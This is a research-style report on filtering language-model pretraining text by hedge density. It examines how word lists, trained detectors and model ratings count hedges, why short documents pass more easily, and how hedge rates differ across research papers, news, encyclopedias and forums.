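# Filtering pretraining text by hedge density: effects on genre and register

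## What a hedge filter does and why document types matter

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "perhaps" or "I think". For example, "the bridge may be unsafe" is a weaker claim than "the bridge is unsafe". A hedge filter scores each document in a collection by how frequently it uses hedges, then keeps the high-scoring documents or repeats them more often. Developers would apply it to the text a language model first trains on, in the hope of making the model honest about uncertainty. But some kinds of writing use many more hedges than others, so the filter also changes how much academic prose, forum talk, legal text and corporate text the model trains on.

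### Pretraining and the scoring of documents

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in long stretches of text that nobody has marked as true or false. The choice of text matters because phrasings that often follow a certain kind of passage in the training text become likely in the model's output after a similar passage.

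Most of that text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was growing by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). Developers discard most of these pages. The survey describes any selection method as a utility function, which gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to determine whether the document stays and sometimes how many times it appears.

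A hedge filter scores each document by its hedge density, the number of hedges per 1,000 words. A blog post of 1,500 words with 30 hedges scores 20. The developer can keep every document above a fixed cut-off, such as 15, or rank the documents and take them from the top until there is enough text. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a ranking in *Organize the Web* when they compared two existing quality filters. They cut 1.6 trillion tokens of web text to 200 billion by removing junk and duplicates, then took the best-scoring documents until they had 30 billion tokens. The keep fraction, meaning the share of the whole corpus that passes the filter, was therefore about 15%. Under a ranking, whether a document is kept depends on what else is in the corpus, so a mildly hedged page could be kept among product listings but dropped among research papers.

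### Why a developer might reward hedging

The developer wants the model to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often its claims are right. If a calibrated model gives a hundred answers marked "80% sure", about eighty of them are correct. Linguistic calibration is the same idea applied to confidence expressed in words, and it requires at least that hedged claims turn out wrong more often than plain ones.

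In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed why a lack of hedging matters. They put multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. Without special instructions, only 5% of the answers expressed any confidence or doubt. When the prompts asked for such expressions, answers with a confident phrase were wrong 47% of the time on average, compared with 68% for answers with a hedge. The hedges were therefore somewhat informative, but most of the models used them less often than confident phrases.

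The same researchers asked 25 people whether they would rely on an answer to a hard trivia question, showing them only its opening words. People relied on plain openings ("The answer is...") nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatically confident ones. When the answer began with a hedge, they looked it up about 90% of the time. A wrong answer without a hedge therefore misleads most readers. The models date from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The result about readers is probably less dated, since it concerns people.

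One part of this study counts against using a hedge filter to remedy models' shortage of hedges. Zhou and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later training stage that rewards the answers people prefer. The base models, which had only been through pretraining, used more hedges than confident phrases, and the pattern reversed after the feedback stage. A reward model (the program that stands in for human judges during that stage) gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. This suggests that the shortage arises after pretraining, so a hedge filter would add hedges at a stage that was not short of them. A stronger tendency to hedge, learned in pretraining, might survive the later stage, but the study did not test that.

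It did recommend adding podcasts, news transcripts and conversations to pretraining data so that models learn a wider range of expressions. That is an argument for more varied sources, but ranking documents by hedge density could easily reduce variety.

The filter can also work as designed and still fail the developer if the model learns to give noncommittal answers, which hedge or avoid a claim whether or not the model is likely to be right. Asked for the capital of France, such a model might answer, "It may be Paris, though accounts could differ." If a model hedges everything, users can't tell which answers to check, and counting hedges won't detect the problem. For example, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an automatic rater that returns 1 if an answer contains no hedging marker and 0 if it contains any. This rater catches flat assertions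 on contested questions, such as what caused the Bronze Age collapse, but it gives 0 to both carefully hedged answers and evasive ones.

### Three sentences with one hedge each

The same difficulty appears in the training text. A scientist writes "the mutation may cause the disease". A company prints "results may vary" under an advertisement. A forum user helping someone with a frozen laptop writes "maybe try restarting it".

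A word counter finds one hedge in each sentence. The scientist's "may" expresses doubt about a fact, which a further experiment could remove. The company knows that results vary and prints the line to lower expectations and prevent complaints. The forum user is mostly being polite. They may also doubt that a restart will help, but "try restarting it" is a suggestion, which cannot be true or false, so the hedge doesn't weaken a claim. Counting hedges per 1,000 words makes the problem worse, because the company's disclaimer gets the highest score for being the shortest, even though it expresses no doubt. If each sentence were a whole document, the company's would score 333, the forum user's 250 and the scientist's 167.

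Hedges are used differently in different document types, so such cases do not average out over billions of pages. A document type is a category of text such as a research paper, a forum thread or a legal notice; terms of service belong to the same type whether a bank or a game studio publishes them. Wettig and colleagues call this "format", define it by a page's style, intent and venue, and distinguish it from topic. In their scheme of 24 formats, a research paper about legal issues counts as academic writing, not as a legal notice.

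Register is the way people habitually write in a given situation. "These findings suggest" belongs to the register of research papers, and "we may share your information with our partners" to that of privacy policies. Writers pick up such phrases along with the genre and often use them without weighing each one. This is partly why a hedge can be better evidence of the kind of document than of how sure its writer was.

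A hedge filter selects the more heavily hedged documents within each type, which is roughly what the developer intended, but it also increases the share of types whose register is full of hedges. That increase can be large for a type that starts small. Academic writing made up 2.7% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues classified, compared with 22.9% for personal blogs. If a filter kept 15% of that corpus overall but 45% of its academic writing, the academic share would triple to 8.1%. The 45% is invented for illustration; actual hedge rates by document type would need to be measured.

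### FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext

Measurements of two existing filters give an idea of how much filtering by a document score can change the mix of documents. Both filters select for what their developers call quality, without counting hedges, and the developers have published enough detail for others to check what the filters do.

To build FineWeb-Edu, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues had a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Rating the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, ran it over 15 trillion tokens and kept documents that scored at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9%. Even the small model took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, while a hedge filter needs little more than a word list.

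The developers worried that the large model would favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts, so they prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. When Wettig and colleagues applied the filter to their own corpus, the share of academic writing still rose from 2.7% to 9.7%, and that of encyclopedia-style articles rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. This may be partly because the score responds to style as well as substance. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) moved from rejection to acceptance. These numbers are approximate because automatic rewriting also introduces errors, as the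 researchers acknowledge, but scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

Li, Fang and colleagues developed DCLM-fasttext, which they describe in *DataComp-LM* (2024). They trained a simple classifier to tell 200,000 good examples from 200,000 random web pages, using single words and pairs of adjacent words. The classifier then scored every document by its similarity to the good examples, and they kept the top 10%. Mechanically, this is the closer match to a hedge filter, since both use only the words on the page.

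Wettig and colleagues describe the reference set of "good" text as mostly conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. But *DataComp-LM* reports that half the examples, 100,000, come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, and the other half from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Either way, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out, the set is dominated by question-and-answer text rather than encyclopedic prose. The developers chose it because models trained on text selected with it scored 3.5 percentage points higher on their main group of benchmarks than models trained on text selected with more conventional sets.

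The filters therefore affect document types differently. The share of comment sections and discussion forums fell from 8.3% to 4.4% under FineWeb-Edu but rose to 12.4% under DCLM-fasttext. News articles fell from 9.0% to 3.9% under DCLM-fasttext. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that this kind of classifier may have learned to treat the news format as a sign of low quality. The paper promotes a rival method, so its criticism may be biased, but the drop in news is consistent with this explanation.

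These shifts account for part of the filters' benchmark gains. Wettig and colleagues trained models on text that matched only each filter's mix of topics and formats, with documents drawn at random within each category. Matching FineWeb-Edu's mix recovered 84% of its average benchmark gain over unfiltered sampling, and matching DCLM-fasttext's recovered 35%. A filter's gain may therefore come mostly or only slightly from changes in genre and subject, and a developer can't tell which from the benchmark score alone.

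### Direct and indirect evidence

A non-exhaustive search found no published experiment that trained a model on a pretraining corpus filtered by hedge density. Such an experiment may exist inside a company or under another name. For now, any statement about how a hedge-filtered model would behave is a prediction.

Linguists and computer scientists have counted hedges in different kinds of text, and their counts are indirect evidence of what the filter would select. The two quality filters also provide indirect evidence, because they show that filtering by a score can greatly change the mix of document types. How much a hedge score would change it has to be calculated from pass rates in the actual corpus.

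The closest experiments on what a model might learn use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), researchers trained GPT-3 to express uncertainty when it gave its top answer a low probability. It learned this only to a limited degree, but its answers were more accurate when it expressed no uncertainty, as intended. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) reports similar training for Gemini 1.0 models, using phrases that stand for particular ranges of probability. In both cases, the training examples matched the wording to the model's own chance of being right. A hedge filter doesn't do this, because the hedges in web text reflect other writers' doubts and writing habits, so good results from fine-tuning lend the filter little support.

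Prompting experiments are even further from filtering, since they don't change the training data. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that inserting "possibly" into test statements improved calibration more consistently than inserting numerical phrases such as "I'm 0% confident". One explanation it offers is that models interpret the numerical phrases less reliably because they are rarer in training data. If that is right, an expression's frequency in pretraining affects how a model handles it, but the experiment could not test this explanation.

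## Choosing what the score counts

To rank documents by hedge density, a developer first needs a way to find the hedges. Counting words from a list and dividing by the document's length takes the least compute. A detector trained on sentences that people have labelled uses the surrounding words to judge whether a particular "may" expresses doubt. A large language model can also rate whole documents against a written rubric, and a smaller model can be trained to predict those ratings, as was done to filter FineWeb-Edu.

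Each of these makes mistakes, but mistakes that are equally common across documents do little harm. A scorer that missed a fifth of the hedges in every document would hardly change the ranking, but one that missed them mostly in forum posts would reduce the forums' share of the corpus.

### Word lists

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), for example, uses a list of twelve entries to measure how confidently models explain their verdicts on everyday disputes: "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain", and any word beginning with "seem" or "appear". The program ignores capitalization and matches whole words, so "maybe" does not also count as "may". It skips texts of fewer than 20 words because their rates are unstable.

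The list comes with a negation rule, which drops a match if "not", "no", "never", "neither", "nor" or "n't" occurs within the three words before it. This makes sense for the confident words that the researchers also counted, since "not clearly" means the opposite of "clearly". It works less well for hedges. "It is not likely to rain" still expresses some doubt, but the rule drops "likely". The rule would also drop the "perhaps" in "the update did not install, perhaps because the disk was full". It keeps the "may" in "employees may not smoke here" because the "not" comes after it, even though the sentence is a ban.

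Checking the words on such a list takes far more work than running it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, then read 200 random occurrences and found that none were hedges. About two-thirds were plain assertions, such as "your reaction is reasonable". They removed the words and warned that such decisions may not suit other kinds of text.

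Web pages differ from the models' explanations that the researchers scored. "Appear" with any ending also matches "appearance", so the score would count hedges in an article about a singer's television appearances. The researchers did not filter out quotations because the explanations rarely contained any, but news articles are full of them. A journalist who writes "the minister said prices might fall" is reporting the minister's doubt as a fact about what the minister said.

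### Four uses of "may"

"May" was the most frequent hedge in the biology texts, news and Wikipedia articles that Szarvas, Vincze and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-Genre and Cross-Domain Detection of Semantic Uncertainty*, examined. Any hedge list will include it, but it has several uses:

- "The tremor may be a side effect of the drug." (doubt)
- "Guests may use the pool until ten." (permission)
- "This product may contain traces of nuts." (liability)
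- "The library reopens in May." (the month)

A program that ignores capitals counts one hedge in each sentence, although only the sentence about the tremor is clearly the kind the developer wants to count. The nut warning is harder to classify than "results may vary" because any bar might contain nuts, but the manufacturer prints the warning on every wrapper, whatever the chance.

Counting only lower-case "may" would exclude most mentions of the month. No equally simple rule separates "may" expressing doubt from "may" granting permission, because the grammar is the same. The errors therefore probably raise the scores of contracts, terms of service and house rules, which grant a lot of permissions, and of pages full of warnings. Szarvas and colleagues found few uses of "may" that were not hedges, but their collections included no legal text or advertising, so their result is little reassurance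 here.

Other words are ambiguous too. "Would" can express doubt, but in "the village would become a town in the 1860s" it states a historical fact. Szarvas and colleagues found "would" especially hard to classify because it has so many functions, some of them typical of news and encyclopedia articles. "Concern" can mean a worry or, in business news, a company.

### First-person hedges in forum posts

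People on forums often hedge by referring to themselves. In *A hedging annotation scheme focused on epistemic phrases for informal language*, Mamani Sanchez and Vogel labelled 3,000 posts from a software company's help forum (16,720 sentences after removing questions and quotations). They found 790 different hedging expressions. Of these, 300 were first-person phrases that disclaim knowledge, such as "I think", "I am not sure" and "IMO" (in my opinion), and 272 were traditional single-word hedges. Versions of "I think" occurred 210 times, compared with 319 for "may" and "maybe" together.

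The 2026 list contains none of these phrases. "IMO you should leave the protection on" scores zero, while "leaving the protection on may be advisable" scores one. A list that suits formal prose therefore undercounts the hedging in forum posts, which gives research papers an advantage in the ranking. Misspellings make the undercount worse, since the forum users wrote "i thinh" and "wuuld", and wrote "I don't know" in 20 different ways.

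Adding the first-person phrases would correct some of this but cause new errors, since "I think" often introduces a firm opinion. Including other common words could also move forums a long way up or down the ranking. Mamani Sanchez and Vogel counted "some" (396 times), "other" (357) and forms of "try" (450) as hedges, and the 2026 list has none of them. The forum labels are uncertain too, because no independent judges checked them and they cover a single forum about software.

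### Detectors trained on labelled sentences

A detector that takes context into account should be able to tell when a word is used as a hedge and when it isn't. The standard test of such detectors is the CoNLL-2010 shared task, a competition with 23 teams (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010, *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*). The main task was to label each sentence as certain or uncertain, and a sentence counted as uncertain if it contained at least one hedge.

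The competition used biomedical text and Wikipedia. The biomedical part had 14,541 training sentences. Its test set had 5,003 sentences from 15 research papers, and 790 (16%) of those sentences were uncertain. The Wikipedia part had 11,111 training sentences and 9,634 test sentences, and 2,234 (23%) of the test sentences were uncertain. That share is probably higher than in Wikipedia as a whole, because the organisers chose paragraphs by looking for editors' complaints about vague wording and for common hedging phrases.

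The organisers ranked the detectors by F-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sentences that are uncertain) and recall (the share of uncertain sentences that the detector flags). The best score was 86.4 out of 100 on the biomedical text but 60.2 on Wikipedia, where the winning detector found just over half of the uncertain sentences.

Much of this gap comes from what the annotators labelled. On Wikipedia they marked "weasel" wording, which makes a vague or unsupported claim sound substantial. This includes "some people claim", but also "legendary", "excellent" and even "clearly". A detector trained on these labels could give an advertisement a high hedge score because it praises a product, so the Wikipedia labels are a poor basis for a hedge filter.

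Later detectors score higher on this test but have not solved it. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You Should Probably Read This*, reached 70.24 on the same Wikipedia sentences. They chose this model after running all their models on the test set, which slightly inflates the score, but the best of the three designs they had chosen beforehand still reached 69.74. They used small neural networks, so a current large model might do better.

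A word list can come close to a trained detector that uses context, at least if someone builds the list from labelled text of the same type. Szarvas and colleagues compared their detectors with a dictionary that flagged any word or pair of words that annotators had marked as a hedge in over half of its occurrences in the training text. On the biomedical sentences, the dictionary scored 81.4 and the best of their trained models scored 87.0. On Wikipedia, the dictionary scored 58.6 and beat both of their trained models.

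### Moving a detector to another genre

Most types of document in a pretraining corpus have no hedge labels. Szarvas and colleagues measured how well a hedge detector trained on one genre works on another. They relabelled 19,473 sentences from biology texts, 20,756 from Wikipedia and 3,123 from news, using one definition of uncertainty for all three and leaving out the weasel wording. They compared each transferred detector with one trained on the target genre. The table gives F-scores for whole sentences.

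| Trained on | Tested on | Score if trained on the tested genre | Score after the move | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Wikipedia | 87.4 | 74.2 | 13.2 |
| Wikipedia | Biology papers | 84.4 | 75.1 | 9.3 |
| Biology | News | 77.1 | 70.5 | 6.6 |
| Wikipedia | News | 77.1 | 74.8 | 2.3 |

When individual hedges were scored instead of sentences, the loss was 14.4 points for a detector trained on biology and applied to Wikipedia, and 0.5 for one trained on Wikipedia and applied to news. News and encyclopedia articles use similar hedges, but the losses on news are also small because they are measured against a detector trained on news, which had very few sentences to learn from.

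Vocabulary caused most of the errors. Biology papers seldom use "allege" or "fear", so a detector trained on them missed many of the reported beliefs in news. Its F-score for hedges of belief in news was 39.1, compared with 68.9 for a detector trained on news. "Or" often signals uncertainty in biology texts, so the detector also flagged many ordinary uses of the word in news and Wikipedia articles. An F-score doesn't show whether missed or false hedges are more common. For a filter, that balance matters more than the F-score itself, because missed hedges lower a document type's rank and false ones raise it.

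Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, ran into this problem when they tried to compare hedging in scientific abstracts and newspaper articles about genetically modified crops. They used a detector trained on the CoNLL-2010 data, but it was too inaccurate on these texts to settle which type hedged more. They also labelled a small sample by hand and found uncertainty in 20% of 75 sentences from abstracts and 28% of 78 from newspapers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even the hand labels were disputable, since one annotator thought that "more than threefold" made a sentence uncertain and the other did not.

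Labelling text from each genre would reduce these errors, but it takes a lot of work. Szarvas and colleagues estimate that an accurate detector needs 3,000 to 5,000 labelled sentences for a new genre, or about 1,000 if it can also learn from existing labels in other genres. For the 24 formats that Wettig and colleagues distinguish, that would be 72,000 to 120,000 sentences, or about 24,000 with the help of existing labels. A detector trained only on the biomedical sentences will be most accurate on research papers and unreliable on most of the web, where nobody has measured whether it overcounts or undercounts hedges.

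### Ratings from a language model

With a written rubric, the developer can ask for something closer to what they want, such as "Give 5 if the writer separates what is known from what is doubtful and gives reasons. Give 0 if the text makes no qualified claims, or if its hedges are standard wording." A capable model could then give no credit to a "may contain nuts" warning, which is hard to do with a word list.

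Some evidence suggests that ratings can pick up what hedge counts miss. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a language model judge the reasoning that three other models wrote out before giving a moral verdict. They asked the judge to look for signs that a model had re-examined its view, and not to count "maybe" or "possibly" without an alternative analysis. QwQ-32B hedged most, with 3.91 hedges per 100 words, but the judge found strong re-examination in only 14% of its reasoning, compared with 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ranking the models by hedges would have put the least careful one first. But the judge sometimes disagreed with human annotators on whether a re-examination was strong or weak, matching them 79% of the time in one check and 85% in another. It was also used on only one narrow kind of text, so it might do worse on web pages.

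Rating documents for hedging takes far more work than counting words from a list. A hedging rubric would need rating and computation on the scale of FineWeb-Edu's, plus some human ratings to check it against.

The large model may also rate careful style as if it were careful content, so a measured academic tone might raise a hedging score, just as Wikipedia style raised FineWeb-Edu scores. The small model can add a further error, because it learns from the ratings without the reasons for them. If most of the highly rated examples are research papers, it may learn to detect citations and section headings instead of hedged claims. Both errors would favour academic and encyclopedic writing. This is an inference, as no published test of a distilled hedging rubric was found. A developer could check for the small model's error by comparing the two models' ratings within each document type, since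 good agreement across the whole corpus could simply mean that both rate research papers highly.

### Why short documents pass more easily

Even if the scorer makes no mistakes, a cut-off on hedge density favours short documents, because chance affects their scores more.

Someone who uses 10 hedges per 1,000 words in the long run will average one hedge in a 100-word forum post, but any given post could easily contain none, or two. If the filter keeps documents with at least 20 hedges per 1,000 words, a post with two hedges passes. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur at a constant average rate, gives the probability. The chance of no hedges is e⁻¹, or 37%, and the chance of exactly one is the same, which leaves 26% for two or more. About a quarter of such posts therefore pass, although their writers hedge at half the required rate.

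A research paper of 5,000 words with the same underlying rate has 50 hedges on average and needs 100 to pass. The chance of that is less than one in a billion. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Length in words | Expected hedges | Hedges needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 39% |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 26% |
| 200 | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.3% |
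| 5,000 | 50 | 100 | under one in a billion |

Even at 15 hedges per 1,000 words, a 5,000-word paper passes only about 0.3% of the time, so the filter would still be more likely to keep the 100-word post from the less cautious writer. Excluding texts of under 20 words, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did, does not solve the problem, because a 50-word text is more likely to pass than a 100-word one. Real hedges tend to cluster, so the exact percentages would differ, but scores would still vary more among short texts.

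The filter can also favor long documents. If a document type's underlying hedge rate is above the cut-off, nearly all of its long documents pass, while many of its short ones fail by chance. But a developer who wants only the most heavily hedged part of a corpus will set the cut-off above the rate of most types, which favors comments, short posts and brief notices.

How the corpus divides text into documents matters for the same reason. A thread might have twenty 100-word posts, again with 10 hedges per 1,000 words. If each post is a separate document, about five pass, but if the whole thread is one 2,000-word document, its chance of passing is less than 1 in 10,000.

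### Hedges per word and hedges per claim

Hedge density also differs from the share of a document's claims that are hedged, which is probably what a developer cares about. Suppose a 1,000-word recipe page makes eight factual claims and hedges four of them, once each. Its density is 4 hedges per 1,000 words, but half of its claims are hedged. A literature review of the same length might make 60 claims and hedge 15 of them, also once each. Its density is 15, though only a quarter of its claims are hedged. A filter based on density would rank the review above the recipe, and one based on the share of hedged claims would do the reverse. For the same share of hedged claims, density is higher in texts that make more claims per word or put several hedges on one claim, as in "this may perhaps suggest".

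Counting uncertain sentences, as in CoNLL-2010, comes a little closer to counting claims, but longer sentences are more likely to be counted. According to Choi and colleagues, the biomedical test sentences averaged 31 words and the Wikipedia ones 21. If both texts had 10 hedges per 1,000 words, 27% of the biomedical sentences and 19% of the Wikipedia ones would contain at least one hedge under a Poisson model.

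A score based on claims would also leave out permissions and requests. But identifying the claims requires a trained model or a language model, which brings back the errors of whichever is used. Short documents remain a problem because a post with a single claim can only score 0% or 100%.

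## Where hedges occur and what they do there

Linguists have counted hedges in research papers, and computational linguists have labelled them in biology texts, news, Wikipedia articles and one software forum. For legal notices, company filings, instructions and product pages, researchers have mostly measured related features, such as vagueness. The hedge counts below show how often hedges occur and give weaker evidence of why writers use them. In none of these counts did researchers also check whether the hedged claims turned out wrong more often than the plain ones.

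### Research papers

*Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) gives an average of 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words for 56 articles from eight disciplines. Marketing has the highest rate, at 20.0, followed by philosophy (18.5), applied linguistics (18.0), biology (13.6) and sociology (13.3). Physics and mechanical engineering both have 9.6, and electrical engineering has 8.2. *Stance and engagement* (Hyland, 2005) swaps the two engineering figures and puts sociology at 14.7, but its other rates are identical, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

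On average, the philosophy papers contained almost four times as many hedges as the physics papers. They were also about twice as long, so their hedge density, which the filter uses, was only about twice as high. With a cut-off of 15 hedges per 1,000 words, the average article in marketing, philosophy or applied linguistics would pass, and the average article in the other five disciplines would fail. A developer who used this cut-off to get more careful science could end up with more marketing scholarship.

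Academic hedges serve three purposes, according to Hyland. They let writers state a claim as precisely as the evidence allows, as when a biologist writes "X may cause Y" because nobody has shown that it does. They also protect the writer's reputation if the claim later fails, and phrases such as "the model implies" help by keeping the writer out of the sentence. Finally, they show respect for readers, often the colleagues and reviewers who decide whether to accept the claim. "We suggest" leaves them room to disagree. One hedge often serves several of these purposes, and it is often impossible to tell which the writer intended.

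Interviews in *Stance and engagement* show that writers can hedge without being in doubt and be in doubt without hedging. A biologist said that colleagues discourage people from nailing "their colours to the mast" because they might not get published. A sociologist preferred to sound strong and committed "even when I'm uncertain". Another thought that nobody knows the work of people who use words like "suggest". These are only a few remarks, but they show that writers consider how readers will receive a hedge as well as whether they believe the claim.

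The differences between disciplines probably have similarly mixed causes. Marketing scholars may have more to doubt than physicists, because researchers who study people control fewer variables. They also share less background with their readers, some of whom work outside universities, and have to work harder to persuade them. Hyland, in *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, links hedging choices to the conventions of each discipline. A change of discipline could therefore change how much someone hedges, and a physicist who moved to a marketing department would presumably hedge more without becoming less certain.

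Hedging conventions also change over time. *Changing Times; Changing Texts* (Hyland, 2023) compared 360 papers from the same journals in four disciplines, published around 1965, in 1985 and in 2015. Between about 1965 and 2015, the hedge rate fell by 36% in applied linguistics and 21% in sociology, but rose by 14% in biology and 8% in electrical engineering. Hyland speculates that social scientists hedge less because they now do more quantitative work and have adopted the style that goes with it. A hedge filter would tend to favour older papers in applied linguistics and newer ones in biology. The rates by discipline that Hyland first published in 1999 may therefore no longer describe current papers well.

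Some of the most informative academic hedging contains no hedge words. In one of Hyland's scientific corpora, about 15% of the hedging consisted of statements about the limits of current knowledge, of a method or of an experiment. "We tested only male mice" gives a reader more information than "may" does, but a hedge count based on a word list would miss it.

### Abstracts, textbooks and radiology reports

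Other kinds of scientific and medical writing hedge at different rates. Vincze (2014), in *Uncertainty Detection in Natural Language Texts*, reports at least one hedge in 22.9% of sentences in biology abstracts and 19.5% of sentences in full biology papers. Under an older set of labels, the rates for the same texts were almost equal, at 17.7% and 17.1%. The older labels already covered questions introduced by "whether". The newer ones add a construction common in abstracts, in which a verb such as "examine" or "investigate" introduces an open question without "whether", as in "we examined the role of the protein in cell growth".

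Abstracts also emphasise what the results imply, which calls for cautious wording. The most common hedge in them was "suggest", with 616 labelled uses in 11,797 sentences, ahead of "may" with 516. The twelve-entry list that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used does not include "suggest".

Hyland compared research articles with university textbooks in three disciplines and found hedges almost three times as often in the articles. If that ratio held for the average article, which has 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, textbooks would have about five. Textbook writers mostly present claims that the field already accepts and keep hedges for predictions, generalisations and ideas that later proved false.

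This contrast is the best evidence here that academic hedges follow the state of knowledge, at least roughly. Writers attach "may" to a new claim and drop it once the claim is established. But the contrast also counts against the filter. A textbook that says without a hedge that cells make proteins in two stages, transcription and translation, expresses the right amount of confidence. The filter would give it a low score and give a higher one to an article on an unsettled question, even if both writers judged their evidence equally well.

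Hedge density varies across other academic genres too. Letters, the short reports that scientists publish quickly in fast-moving fields, averaged 12 hedges per 1,000 words in a corpus of 90 texts. Hyland also cites research showing that editorials and review articles contain more hedges than research papers and medical case reports, and that popular science contains fewer. Editorials present opinions and case reports describe patients, so a filter that favors hedged text could select more opinion and fewer observations from the same medical journal.

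On the older labels, 13.4% of sentences in radiology reports had hedges, a smaller share than in the abstracts or the papers. But the hedges often concern something important. A radiologist who writes that a partly collapsed lung is "possible" is telling another doctor how far to trust the diagnosis. Politeness and self-protection may also play a part, but this is close to the kind of hedging the developer wants, and the filter would rank these reports below a typical abstract.

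### News

Journalists use hedge words largely to report what other people believe or expect. Szarvas and colleagues divided the hedges in their collections into four types. Doubt includes words such as "may" and "suggest", belief covers what someone thinks or expects, investigation covers questions still under study, and condition consists mostly of "if" and "would". Dividing their counts by the number of sentences gives the following rates per 100 sentences.

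| Text | Doubt | Belief | Investigation | Condition | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology abstracts | 21.0 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 29.5 |
| Biology papers | 17.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 27.0 |
| News | 9.8 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 23.1 |
| Wikipedia | 8.5 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 15.7 |

The Wikipedia figure for doubt uses a corrected count of 1,771 instead of the published 1,171. The totals in the source only add up with 1,771, and the ten most common words expressing doubt already account for 1,397 uses.

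If a score counted all four types, news would come fairly close to biology papers. If it counted only expressions of doubt, news would have little more than half their rate. A short list built around "may", "might" and "perhaps" is closer to the second count, so it would probably rank news lower. The difference between news and science is uncertain. Vincze's figure for news is 17.7% of sentences, lower than for biology abstracts and papers. Choi and colleagues found slightly more uncertainty in newspapers than in abstracts, but their sample was too small to settle the question.

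The most common hedge in the news collection was "expect", with 75 labelled uses, compared with 43 for "may". In sentences such as "analysts expect profits to fall", journalists name the source so that readers can judge how reliable the information is. In scientific papers, writers are more likely to use "it is believed that" with a citation.

A news story can also cite one source through another, as when it mentions a newspaper's report that a company said it would double its assets. The company, the newspaper and the writer may each have a different degree of confidence that this will happen, but a hedge count doesn't distinguish between them. Journalists also use "allege" and "accuse" for legal reasons, because calling a defendant a thief before the verdict risks a lawsuit. Hedges in news are therefore often informative, but the doubt they express tends to belong to someone other than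 the writer.

### Encyclopedias

Wikipedia's measured hedge rate depends heavily on what the annotators count. Vincze reports three sets of labels for the same 20,756 sentences. In the first, made for the CoNLL-2010 competition, 22.7% of sentences were labelled uncertain. The share fell to 12.6% in a second set, which left out vague and subjective wording, and rose to 35.3% in a third, which included all such wording. Wikipedia's hedge rate is therefore lower than that of biology papers under one definition and far higher under another. All three rates are probably too high for Wikipedia as a whole because of how the competition's organisers chose the paragraphs.

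Vague and subjective wording includes weasel phrases such as "some people say", approximations such as "approximately 86,000 inhabitants", and peacock terms such as "brilliant", which present opinion as fact. Even people find these hard to identify. When two linguists labelled the same 200 articles, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.45 to 0.48, where 1 is complete agreement.

A writer who puts "approximately" in front of a population figure is showing that the figure is imprecise. Weasel wording, such as "Many consider it the finest bridge in Europe", instead makes a claim sound widely accepted without giving readers a way to check it, and the writer may have no doubts about the claim. Wikipedia's editors discourage such phrases, so a filter that counts them as hedges would favour the articles that most need editing.

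Vincze's annotators did not label a weasel phrase as uncertain if the sentence had a citation or the next sentence supplied the missing detail. A program that counts words can't easily make that exception. It would give a well-sourced sentence beginning "some historians believe" the same score as an unsourced one, and many cleaned corpora have lost the footnote markers needed to distinguish them.

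Ordinary hedges in encyclopedias are more useful than weasel words. "May" was labelled as expressing doubt 721 times, and "perhaps" 51 times. A writer who says a ship in a game is "possibly" named after one in a film is reporting real uncertainty. A score limited to such words would avoid the worst of the problem with weasel words, but it would rank most encyclopedia articles low.

### Forums and question-and-answer sites

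Mamani Sanchez and Vogel did not give an overall hedge rate for the software forum described in the previous section, but their counts for single words can be compared with those from other genres. The table shows labelled uses per 100 sentences, calculated from their counts and those of Szarvas and colleagues.

| Text | "may" | "suggest" | "think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology abstracts | 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
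| Biology papers | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Wikipedia | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| News | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Software forum | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

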